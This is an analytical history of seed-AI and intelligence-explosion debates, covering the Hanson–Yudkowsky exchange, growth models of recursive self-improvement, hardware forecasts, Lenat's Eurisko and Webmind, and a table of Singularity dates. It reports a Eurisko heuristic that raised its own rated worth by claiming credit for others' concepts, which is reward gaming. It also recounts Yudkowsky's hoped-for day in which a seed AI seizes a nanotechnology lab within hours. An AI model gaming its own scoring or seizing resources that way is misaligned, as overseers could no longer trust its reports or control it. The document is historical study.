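Self-improvement would speed up if each doubling took less than twice as much research as the one before, and run down if it took more. Sullivan's observation suggests that doublings in computer chips had been getting harder at a fast rate, since better tools and more engineers had produced only a steady rate of doubling. This is not conclusive, because the engineers themselves thought no faster in 1998 than in 1958.

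### One project or a whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject on a blog in late 2008. MIRI later published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden rise from modest ability to overwhelming power.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools useful for improving one another and keeps the improvements secret. It plans to continue until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly expand and dominate most industries. He asked what evidence would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that no more than three such bursts of mutual improvement in all of history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

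Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He understood what was coming far better than his rivals, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that besides a few key ideas, most tools need "thousands of small insights" that a large community of builders and users accumulates.

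Yudkowsky replied that the important factor was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world but Engelbart had not. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one of his later posts in the debate, he compared Engelbart to an investor whose bonds pay too little interest for him to buy many more. He said the same of Eurisko, Lenat's self-modifying program.

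Engelbart's work is therefore a weak test of seed AI, because his tools did little to improve the minds that made them. But this reply doesn't answer Hanson's point about small insights. If intelligence also depends on a vast stock of particular knowledge and skills, a project with one brilliant idea about architecture would still have to acquire that stock, while the rest of the world kept adding to its own. Yudkowsky would have to argue that a sufficiently intelligent program could produce the small insights itself, faster than everyone else combined.

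Hanson accepted that growth could become very fast. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) had already suggested that the whole world economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth in about a century and a half. But he expected the gains to spread. Firms buy from one another, share technical standards and copy their competitors, all of which reduces the leader's advantage. In his view, information leaked much more freely when farming and industry began than when life did, so no single group of farmers or manufacturers eliminated all the others.

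Yudkowsky thought that applying a capable process to itself should produce either a halt or an explosion. The LessWrong summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008) describes the chance of anything resembling progress on a human scale as "unbelievably low". He put the idea in mathematical form in his comments a few days later. He started with a process whose progress depends on time, y = F(t), and made its speed depend on its progress so far, dy/dt = F(y). If F is exponential, this becomes dy/dt = eʸ. The solution starting from zero is y = −ln(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

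He accepted that most AIs would not take off like this, and that a process whose output is flat can stay stuck for a billion years. Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said it left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. He also thought it an open question which AIs, if any, would follow it. The main weakness of the argument is that it gives no reason to expect an AI's speed of improvement to rise exponentially with its ability. The mathematics shows only what would happen if it did.

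### Intel's computers

*Sustained Strong Recursion* also included a thought experiment about how much computers already helped to improve computers. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel had to design its chips on ten-year-old machines, or could use machines from ten years in the future. In the post itself, he guessed that neither would matter much. The doubling time for chips might be 19 months with the old machines or 17 with the future ones, instead of 18.

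A commenter called Jed, who had run an AI laboratory in Intel's process engineering group, disagreed. He said that more computing power did lead to faster progress, probably in close to direct proportion, because engineers relied on simulations of the chips and the physics of making them. He guessed that computers from ten years in the future might make a design cycle hundreds of times faster. But the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and faster computers would not speed up many of the physical experiments needed to improve it. Yudkowsky admitted that he had had no idea how much Intel relied on physics simulations.

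Jed's account supports both sides. It means a strong feedback loop already existed in an ordinary industry, as Sullivan had said ten years earlier. But chips had become hundreds of times more complex while design cycles stayed about the same length, so the added difficulty had offset the gains in speed. Where the work depended on physical experiments, thinking faster would not have been enough.

### *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*

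By 2013 Yudkowsky had changed his mind about formal models. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he called for people to write down their assumptions about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much better a mind becomes at improving minds when it spends its effort on doing so. Others could then check those assumptions against history. He quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought the key issue was whether a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design.

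Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In one, the "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work. An AI that puts w units of work into itself gets back only log(w), and if it reinvests that, it gets log(w + log(w)). With 100 units of work, the successive returns are 4.61, 4.65 and 4.65, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. People might build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that a million copies of it accomplished little more than one.

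In an "intelligence combustion", AIs gradually take over more of the economy's mental work and growth speeds up, perhaps until the economy takes between a month and a year to double. No single AI matters much compared with an economy of seven billion people. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

In an "intelligence explosion", one system finds improvements it can use right away, such as better software or more rented computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. By the time these run out, it is clever enough to invent molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky favoured this outcome, and his main evidence was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he inferred that better brains had not become exponentially harder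 to produce. He also repeated his earlier point that human culture advances with fixed brains, while an AI can improve its own.

He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". Time is a rough measure of evolution's effort, and nobody has a scale for comparing the two steps. The point about fixed brains is stronger because it identifies a kind of investment that people have never been able to make, but it doesn't show how large the returns would be. Yudkowsky listed the date of an intelligence explosion among the things that people would like to know but probably can't.

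### Measuring the returns

Recent work starts from software rather than whole minds. Ord traces many of the models to a 1995 equation by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

In the AI version, A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much useful thinking it gets from a given computer. L is the amount of research labour and δ is its basic productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, which was Hanson's point about doubling the number of engineers. The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find.

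Once AIs can do the research as well as people, the labour available is the computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. Substituting this gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this becomes the earlier growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Software progress therefore accelerates towards a blow-up if λ is greater than β, and grows more slowly than an exponential if λ is less than β.

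In principle, λ/β can be calculated from the past record. If efficiency and human research labour have both grown at steady rates, the equation implies that λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. For example, if efficiency doubled twice while labour doubled once, the ratio is 2, and handing the research to AIs would set off an explosion. There would be no explosion if the ratio were a half, with efficiency doubling only once while labour doubled twice.

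A ratio above 1 in the past would be limited evidence about the future. Ord points out that whether growth blows up depends on the whole curve, including the part nobody has reached. Ideas might later become much harder to find, or easier. Measurements of AI progress are also rough, and when the ratio is close to 1, a small error in the estimate can reverse the prediction.

Whether progress seems to speed up or run down also depends on the scale used to measure it. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, plotted the ratings of chess programs since the 1980s and found an almost straight line, although computing power and algorithmic efficiency had both grown exponentially. Measured in rating points, this looks like strong evidence for a fizzle. On the Elo scale used in chess, however, a fixed difference in points multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed amount, so the same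 record is exponential if one measures the odds instead, as Ord notes. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

Measuring efficiency avoids this difficulty, but the resulting model describes only a growing number of workers of the same ability. Ord therefore calls it a model of a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on becoming smarter. However, he doubts that unlimited computing power would make current kinds of AI good at tasks where nobody can easily score the answers.

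### Experiments and waiting time

AI systems that do research need computers to run experiments as well as to think. The equation above has no separate term for experiments, and this matters most when C is fixed. A million AI researchers sharing one cluster of chips may spend much of their time waiting for results. The effects of labour and experiments are also hard to separate in the historical record. If past research teams had more computing power every year, some of the progress attributed to labour in the equation came from extra experiments.

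More efficient software would relieve part of the shortage, since the same chips could run more experiments. This helps if small experiments are a good guide to how large systems behave, but much less if researchers have to test their ideas at the full scale of the newest models.

In the original doubling argument, computers became infinitely fast in year four. A delay of this kind would prevent that. Suppose that the first two-year doubling consists of 18 months of thinking and six months of experiments, and that only the thinking gets faster. The waits between doublings would be 2 years, 1.25 years, 0.875 years and so on, shrinking toward six months. After ten years the computers would have doubled in speed about 14 times, making them about 16,000 times faster. Without AI researchers, they would have doubled five times and been 32 times faster.

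Ord proves a general version of this. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time". If improvement comes in separate steps, it can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, however large the steps are. He discusses a 2025 proposal by Eth and Davidson in which AI systems repeatedly shorten the training of their successors, and expects the training time to reach a minimum eventually.

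The shortest time a round of self-improvement can take depends on what the AI is improving. By Ord's estimates, an AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but developing a better way to train the model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades. The fastest rounds improve only a small part of what makes an AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

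Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress would go through several phases. It would be exponential while people do the research, then speed up as AIs take over and the generation time falls. Once that time can fall no further, progress would settle into a new, much faster exponential, and it would finally level off as the AI nears some limit on its ability. The mathematics doesn't determine how far above human level that limit lies. Ord adds that the danger doesn't depend on a blow-up. If AIs merely made research ten times faster, the world would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

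## Why did its developers think it could be done soon?

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI built by 2010, preferably by 2005. He called this a target and "not the most likely date", and chose it because he feared destructive nanotechnology would arrive at about that time. Without a special effort, he expected AI to take roughly ten years longer.

Although the deadline gave Yudkowsky and Goertzel a reason to hurry, they needed other reasons to think they could finish in time. They had several, some much better than others.

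### Computers as powerful as a brain

Nobody in 2000 knew how to program a mind, but it seemed possible to estimate how powerful a computer a mind would need. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement, and robot vision programs did a similar job, so he could use them to estimate how much computing the retina's work would take.

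Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections in each image and processes about ten images a second:

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second

In the 1980s, he had multiplied a retina figure of the same size by about 10,000 to cover the whole brain, which gave 10¹³ operations a second. In *The Universal Robot*, he described this as the power of ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers.

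His book *Mind Children* (1988) projected the historical fall in the price of computing forward. At that rate, a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10¹³ operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The two dates are consistent if the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, because a ten-thousandfold fall in price over 20 years takes about 13 doublings.

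The great strength of this argument is that it tolerates large errors. Ten is about 2 multiplied by itself 3.3 times, so a brain that needs ten times more power than Moravec thought delays the date by only 3.3 doublings. His 1998 paper gives three doubling times for different periods:

| Doubling time | Delay if the estimate is 10 times too low | 100 times too low | 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
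| 24 months (after the Second World War) | 6.6 years | 13.3 years | 19.9 years |
| 18 months (1980s) | 5 years | 10 years | 14.9 years |
| 12 months (late 1990s) | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that his own estimate for the brain had risen a hundredfold, from 10¹² in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. The last increase came from scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. His 1998 figures give the brain 100,000 times the volume of the retina but only 1,000 times as many neurons, so the same retina leads to either 10¹⁴ or 10¹².

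In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also considered a requirement of 10¹⁷ operations a second, enough to simulate every neuron separately. Even with that requirement, he expected supercomputers to be fast enough by 2015 or 2024, depending on how quickly their speed doubled.

Moravec doubted that anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person, so he expected humanlike robots only when the hardware cost about $1,000. Yudkowsky planned to rent the best supercomputer for just a few days, so the relevant date for a seed AI was the earlier one, when a supercomputer would be powerful enough.

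All of this concerns the computer and leaves out the program. Moravec's own adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that computers were already powerful enough and that researchers lacked theory. He joked that they needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. If McCarthy was right, nobody could use a chart of computer prices to predict when AI would arrive.

Moravec argued that AI programs had improved about as fast as the computers available to researchers. At the end of the 1980s, widely available computers could carry out 10 million instructions a second, and good programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built letter detectors. Once computers passed 100 million instructions a second, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

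This is a serious reply to McCarthy, because it shows that computing power can replace some human insight. But the programmers could tell whether a letter had been read correctly, and nobody had such an easy way to measure progress towards general intelligence. The computing power a mind needs also depends on how efficient its design is.

Moravec had also been too optimistic before. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he thought engineers could close a millionfold gap between computers and brains in ten years. But AI researchers' computers stayed at about a million instructions a second until around 1990, because progress went into making them cheaper. So a fast enough computer could exist without anyone using it for AI.

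### Eurisko

Yudkowsky had one working example of a program that changed its own methods, Lenat's Eurisko. Lenat conceived it in 1976, after his earlier program, the Automated Mathematician (AM), had largely stopped producing good ideas. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics. It altered and combined concepts to reach arithmetic, prime numbers and a version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. After about 200 discoveries, the share of good ideas fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent.

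Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets and which did not suit numbers. He wanted a program that could develop new heuristics as it went along, but this was much harder than he expected. AM had invented concepts by making small changes to short pieces of LISP code. In *EURISKO*, his main account of the program, Lenat explained that such changes often produced useful mathematics because LISP and mathematics are closely related. But the same changes to a heuristic almost always produced a rule that was useless or worse.

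He therefore designed a language that divides each heuristic among dozens of labelled "slots" for its conditions, actions and other properties. One slot held a number for the heuristic's worth, and another recorded its creator. A small change to one slot now usually produced a rule that was still meaningful. Eurisko chose a topic, then a task within it, then heuristics that might help, and afterwards reviewed the results. Because it stored heuristics the same way as other concepts, it could also apply them to one another.

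In 1981, Lenat entered Eurisko in the American championship of Traveller, a naval wargame set in space. Players designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat gave the program 146 concepts from the game, and over several weeks it simulated about 10,000 battles. It adjusted its fleets and turned the lessons into new heuristics. For example, it found that ships could easily carry enough armour to withstand energy guns, and lowered the worth it assigned to those guns from 500 to 100.

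Most of the human players built about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It lost 50 ships in its first battle but destroyed 19 of its opponent's 20, and went on to win the tournament. The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and published the final version only about a week in advance, but Eurisko won again. They then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he won a third time, so he withdrew. The second win is better evidence of learning than the first, because some of the heuristics Eurisko had found under the old rules still worked under the new ones.

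Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons used Eurisko to invent three-dimensional microelectronic devices. The program generated an arrangement of parts, calculated how it would behave, checked whether that behavior matched any function it knew how to use, and evaluated the result. Three experiments produced some novel designs and design rules. One of Eurisko's circuit designs, a memory cell, was of limited use because it would have worked most efficiently on the surface of a Möbius strip, a loop with a half twist in it.

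Lenat did much of the work himself. He left Eurisko running each night, and in the morning he encouraged the promising ideas and removed mistakes. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the Traveller win and the program 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. He had also designed the language that made Eurisko's changes to its heuristics meaningful.

Eurisko did worst when it worked on itself. One new heuristic did nothing useful but kept rising in worth, because it found the most highly rated new concepts and entered its own name as their creator. Other heuristics triggered themselves endlessly. Lenat had stored the procedure that controlled Eurisko in a form the program could rewrite, but he reported that its attempts had "always resulted in bugs", partly because it contained too little knowledge about programming. It did make some other parts of itself more efficient.

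In 1984, Lenat turned to Cyc because he had concluded that programs like Eurisko soon run out of ideas unless they start with a vast amount of common-sense knowledge. Yudkowsky was more hopeful. He thought that matching Eurisko would be enough for the first stages of his plan, and that a thousand programmers would be experimenting with Eurisko if its source code were available. Without the code, outsiders could not find out how well Eurisko would have done without Lenat.

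### Programs that work on programs

Yudkowsky called source code "the ancestral savannah of computer-based intelligence". He hoped to give an AI a sense for code that people lack. This was also a reason to expect results soon, because self-improvement requires programming skill.

Lenat had given a more practical reason in the 1981 paper *The Nature of Heuristics*. A program that makes discoveries needs the results of its experiments. In molecular biology, it could suggest an experiment but not carry one out with the technology of the time. Mathematics, programming and games take place entirely inside the computer, so the program can try an idea and get the result immediately. It can likewise observe its own heuristics at work.

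This is a good reason to expect AI to make early progress in programming. But as with the Gödel machine, the easiest improvements to confirm are the least ambitious. A program can time a new sorting routine in moments, but it would have to test a new way of thinking on many different problems, including some outside the computer.

### Had anyone really tried?

By 2000, AI researchers had been making and breaking promises for decades. Yudkowsky thought this record was almost irrelevant, because Eurisko was the only attempt anyone had made to build a true artificial mind. Other good work, such as David Marr's research on vision, dealt with a single aspect of intelligence. He found the lack of other attempts "oddly comforting", since it meant there was no long history of failure. He argued that weak computers had led early researchers to adopt theories that promised intelligence from a few simple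 principles.

Goertzel made a similar case in *The Webmind AI Engine* (2001), with figures from Peter Voss, a freelance AI theorist. Voss said that 80 per cent of people in AI did not want to work on general intelligence, that academic journals and funding bodies pushed 80 per cent of the others into different work, and that 80 per cent of those who remained started from wrong ideas. This leaves 8 out of 1,000 researchers, and Voss added that nearly all of these lacked the resources to carry out their ideas.

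These percentages were guesses, and using the last one required knowing which ideas about intelligence were right. Voss and Goertzel were correct that most AI research was narrow, but if hardly anyone had tried to build a whole mind, there was no record of progress from which to predict success within ten years.

Goertzel listed several projects that had once seemed to aim at general intelligence, including Cyc, Allen Newell's problem-solving program SOAR, and the company that Danny Hillis founded to build brain-like computers. He no longer counted them as competitors because they had changed their goals or abandoned the attempt. But teams often lower their ambitions because the original goal proves too hard, so counting only the projects that never gave up leaves out many of the failures.

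### Internet time

Yudkowsky believed that effort could bring the date forward. He wanted AI to develop as fast as the World Wide Web had grown, a pace the industry called "Internet time". He argued that each brilliant idea attracts more programmers to an open-source project, while in a closed project it uses up more of the budget. The companies he hoped to attract could save a lot, since by his figures information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States.

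Yudkowsky allowed about four years to attract a substantial number of users, after which "it should be possible to do the rest of the work in six". Six years was simply the time left before 2010. He called his development times "wild guesses" and wrote that nobody could estimate how long true research would take.

He also set out what different amounts of money would buy:

| Funding | What Yudkowsky expected it to pay for |
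|---|---|
| $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available | Two developers for at least three years, one on Flare and himself on Aicore |
| About $10 million | Full development teams, professional writers and perhaps a minimal Elisson project |
| $100 million to $1 billion | Full Elisson research, related cognitive science and possibly a supercomputer |

With the largest sum, he thought the Singularity Institute "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity", and perhaps in time. He warned that these figures might not even be the right order of magnitude. For comparison, he noted that the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, had spent $404,000 in 1997.

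In a March 1999 post, Yudkowsky wrote that his movement had "less money than time and brains". But *The Plan to Singularity* states that a transhuman AI would take more genius than any single breakthrough in history. He quoted a version of McCarthy's joke that called for 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. He hoped that, after the work of Lenat and others, another 0.3 Manhattan Projects and one Drexler would be enough, and he aspired to be the Drexler. If he fell short, he could only hope that somebody else would turn up. Still, he believed that the ideas he already had would be good enough, though he expected to laugh at them in five years.

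Money and volunteers can greatly speed up a project when somebody knows what to build. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Flare and Aicore, unlike most open-source projects, were entirely new ideas, and he expected volunteers to disagree severely about how minds should work. When he switched to a small private team in 2000, he gave up the industry that was supposed to speed up the work and relied on his new theory instead.

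### Webmind's unfinished program

Unlike Yudkowsky, Goertzel already had a large program running. His team had 50 scientists and engineers at its peak. Goertzel wrote in *Digital Intuition* that by the end of 2000 they had written nearly all the code their design required.

The Webmind AI Engine stored its knowledge as a network of nodes and links. Small programs moved through the network, looked for patterns and added nodes and links to represent them. Modules for reasoning, language, numerical data and other purposes shared this network, and Goertzel hoped that general intelligence would emerge from their interaction. At the start of 2001, all the modules in version 0.5 ran together for the first time, on a network of millions of nodes and billions of links.

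Goertzel expected to need 18 to 24 months to finish a version that could hold intelligent conversations, if he could replace the money he had lost in the bankruptcy. He thought it could learn to rewrite its own source code a couple of years after that. He believed nobody had built such a system before partly because computers had only just become powerful enough.

This case was more concrete than Yudkowsky's, because much of the remaining work looked like ordinary engineering. But version 0.5 was too slow for most products, and its hundreds of interacting settings made it hard to adjust. The team hoped that three to six months of redesign would make it faster by several orders of magnitude. They had already rebuilt the core once, and their attempts to make the program learn language without supervision had failed.

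The company's experience with products was another warning. The team found that it could predict markets and sort texts with simpler programs that used only parts of the AI Engine. This made business sense, but it meant the tasks customers would pay for did not yet need the full system's general intelligence.

Goertzel was confident in the design partly because his team could go through any book on cognitive science or human psychology and explain how the design accounted for every aspect of the mind it covered. This shows that the design was broad, but not that a program built from it would be able to think.

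### Earlier promises

Goertzel admitted that his forecasts were "very gutsy" and resembled earlier ones that had not come true. He thought this time was different because of better computers and advances in cognitive science.

Some members of the Extropians list doubted this reasoning. In October 2000, in a thread with Yudkowsky's name in the title, Andrew Lias complained that believers in human-level AI had "repeatedly embarrassed" themselves with overconfident dates. He agreed that an intelligence explosion would become possible, but thought it might come the next day or in five hundred years, because nobody knew what would speed it up or hold it back.

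Eugene Leitl replied that this was too harsh, since people can give probabilities without knowing the exact date, and arrival the next day was far less likely than arrival some decades away. Leitl was right, but Lias still had a point about how confident a forecaster should be. Someone who knows the trend in computer prices but not how many discoveries are still missing should spread those probabilities over a long period.

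Lyle Burkhead had been blunter in March 1999, when he told the list that its talk of seed AI and nanotechnological war was as out of touch with reality as Scientology. Yudkowsky answered that seeing reality clearly means accepting all the possibilities, and that no "mysterious protective field" prevents people from destroying themselves. That fairly answers someone who finds the danger absurd, but it gives no reason to think an AI could be ready in time.

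## What dates did optimists and pessimists give?

Between 1993 and 2008, people who thought seriously about machine intelligence gave dates for it ranging from 2002 to many centuries away. Some of that spread comes from real disagreement, and the rest from lumping together different kinds of statement.

In little more than a year, Yudkowsky made four kinds of statement about seed AI: forecasts, targets, deadlines and hopes. A forecast is the date when its author expects something to happen, a target is the date by which a project is meant to finish, and a deadline is the date after which finishing would be too late. A hope is what the author would like to happen, however unlikely. His dates seem to contradict each other if they are all read as forecasts.

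The target of 2005 to 2010 in *The Plan to Singularity* was also Yudkowsky's deadline for finishing before nanotechnology arrived, so it does not show how hard he thought AI was. He called the plan an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it described how to change the future rather than predicting it. He warned that his movement could not count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020.

In a mailing-list post of March 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that the "most realistic estimate for a seed AI transcendence is 2020", and that the most optimistic date for Elisson, his planned seed AI, was 2006. The other route to superhuman intelligence, in which a person is enhanced first, would need much more advanced nanotechnology. He put that at 2025 at the earliest and 2040 more realistically.

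Seven months later, Yudkowsky (1999) described in *The next 100 months* how he would like events to go. Little happens until July 2007, when the Singularity Institute asks to use "Planetary Computing Day", a monthly custom of donating the world's spare computer time to charity. The seed AI starts running on 8 January 2008. At nine in the morning it gets past its last bottleneck, by ten it controls a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement, and by two in the afternoon the Singularity has happened everywhere, with "No time to panic." The date falls just inside the hundred months of the title, which is probably why he picked it.

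### Current Rate No Singularity

Yudkowsky's plan also contains dates he labelled CRNS, for "Current Rate No Singularity". Each is the year a technology would arrive if progress kept its present pace, nobody made a special effort, and no other technology on his list arrived first. He put AI at 2020 and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, at 2040. Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality might appear in 2015, and devices connecting brains to computers in 2020.

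These dates don't form a timeline of the future, because each one leaves out the effects of the others. Nanotechnology, for example, had a CRNS date of about 2010. If it had arrived then, it might have brought AI forward by supplying much faster computers, or led to a war that prevented AI altogether. In either case AI would not have arrived in 2020, its CRNS date, but that date would still have been a fair measure of how far away AI had been.

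Yudkowsky used the dates to work out which technologies could win a race. Counting from 2000, AI was 20 years away at the current rate, so research would have to go twice as fast on average to finish by 2010 and four times as fast to finish by 2005. Uploading was 40 years away, so it would have to go four times as fast to arrive by 2010 and eight times as fast by 2005. He also thought that AI was easy to invest in and uploading much harder to speed up, so he considered the AI race winnable and the uploading race "basically impossible".

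The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on knowing the current rate. For nanotechnology, Yudkowsky started from a published prediction of Drexler's, turned it into a spread of probabilities, and shifted it when he heard of new laboratory results. For AI he gave a single year and admitted that he was not explaining where his numbers came from, although he recommended in the same document expressing beliefs "in curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties". A spread would have mattered because, if AI could plausibly have taken until 2060 at the current rate, doubling the pace would still have left it twenty years late.

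### The main statements

Yudkowsky's early essay *Staring into the Singularity* gave one of the best-known dates, 2021. He based it on the speed of computers, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's power, and added that he would personally like to do it sooner. The *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, gives 2021 as his date for the Singularity itself. The essay's wording could also refer to the year when computers match the brain. In that case, his series of ever-shorter doublings would have ended four years later, in 2025.

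The other is from Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) distinguishes his two dates, which people often confuse. Kurzweil expected an AI able to do everything a human can do by 2029, and the Singularity by 2045, when people would have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

| Made in | Author | What was to happen | Date | Kind of statement |
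|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any route | 2005 to 2030 | Forecast |
| 1996 | Yudkowsky | A Singularity driven by faster computers | 2021 | Calculation from a trend |
| 1997–98 | Bostrom | Superintelligence | By about 2033 | A case for taking the date seriously |
| March 1999 | Yudkowsky | A seed AI far surpasses humans | 2020; 2006 at the most optimistic | Forecast |
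| October 1999 | Yudkowsky | A seed AI succeeds in a single day | 8 January 2008 | Hope |
| 1999–2000 | Yudkowsky | A finished seed AI | 2005 to 2010 | Target, set by a deadline |
| 1999–2000 | Yudkowsky | AI without extra effort or help from other listed technologies | 2020 | CRNS date |
| About 2001 | Singularity Institute | Its own AI becomes more intelligent than humans | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Forecast, dependent on funding |
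| 2001 | Goertzel | "Real AI" | 2002 to 2005 | Forecast, dependent on funding |
| 2001 | Goertzel | An AI that can modify its own source code | 2003 to 2008 | Forecast, dependent on funding |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 | Forecast |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | The Singularity | 2045 | Forecast |

These people were predicting different events. Vinge's range is for superhuman intelligence reached by any of four routes. Goertzel's second date is for an AI that has started to improve itself while its human engineers also keep improving it, which is well short of surpassing humanity. His "real AI" was only the planned conversational program.

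The forecasts differ most on how soon the Singularity would follow human-level AI. In the scenario Yudkowsky hoped for, the change from one to the other takes one working day, so both have the same date. Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity sixteen years later, in 2045. Someone who accepted Kurzweil's date for human-level AI but Yudkowsky's view of self-improvement would have put the Singularity in 2029 as well.

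*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* discusses three definitions of "Singularity". One is a "prediction horizon", beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. Some people put it at around 2035, but this horizon moves further out as time passes, so nobody could check in 2035 whether it had arrived.

### Dates from computer charts

Most of the dates between 2015 and 2040 came from comparing computers with the brain, as Moravec had done, and adding some years for software. According to AI Impacts, the AI researcher David Waltz expected human-level hardware in 2017 and thought the AI might take another twenty years. In a 1993 post, Dani Eder chose 2035 based on the computer trend and the historical growth of the human population, which on a certain curve becomes infinite at about that time. The population argument was poor even in 1993, because population growth had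 been slowing since the 1960s.

Some forecasts made by this method had already failed. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear in the twentieth century. In 1970 he changed his estimate to 1993, give or take a decade, if good enough components became available or somebody came to understand language well. Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising success within thirty years, so he gave calendar years to keep his own thirty-year forecast from sliding forward.

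He also reported that experts disagreed about how close computers were to matching the brain. At a workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines in August 1992, a minority believed the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most participants thought computers would catch up in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than people assumed, in which case computers could be short by a factor of ten billion.

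If computing power doubles every 18 months, a factor of a thousand takes 15 years and a factor of ten billion takes about 50. Human-equivalent hardware, without the software, would therefore arrive in 2007 on the first view and 2042 on the last. Vinge thought that if the last view was right, the trend itself might level off, because engineers would need increasingly intelligent tools to design ever more complicated chips and might not have them. The world would then have very powerful computers in which nothing ever "woke up".

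He also expected software development to involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", so he thought intelligent machines would arrive only after computers had become much more powerful than brains. He gave no figure for this delay.

Bostrom's lower estimate of the brain's power implied that suitable supercomputers would arrive between 2004 and 2008, but he thought AI researchers might wait another ten years to use them. The latest year in his higher estimate was 2024, and adding ten years gives 2034, almost exactly the end of the first third of the century. He proposed that the software copy the brain's methods of learning, and guessed that neuroscientists might understand those methods well enough by 2012.

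He was optimistic because the brain's cortex seems flexible. In one experiment, scientists rerouted the nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind since early childhood can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one kind of tissue can learn such different jobs, it may follow only two or three learning rules, and researchers would not need to copy a vast inborn design.

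This was a good reason to think the missing knowledge might be small, but not to expect it in fifteen years. Bostrom called the figure "a wild guess" and defended it by pointing to how much neuroscience had changed in the previous fifteen years. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had set out a case for superintelligence by 2033 without denying that there was a case against it, and that he put the probability at less than 50 per cent.

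Kurzweil was more confident about software. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the management writer Tom Peters's website, he said that reproducing the brain's abilities takes between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected a supercomputer to reach this speed by the end of the decade and a $1,000 computer to reach it by 2020. His date of 2029 left nine years after that for the rest of the work. He thought this was enough because he believed the knowledge needed for the software was also growing exponentially.

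### Dates from an idea

Forecasters who thought that the missing ingredient was insight gave both the earliest and the latest dates. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 paper shows why. He estimated that a general theory of intelligence would take one to fifty years, and that a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability would follow ten or fifteen years later, which gives a range from 1996 to 2050. Nearly all of the uncertainty is in the first step, so people who believed that they already had such a theory could subtract up to fifty years from the estimate.

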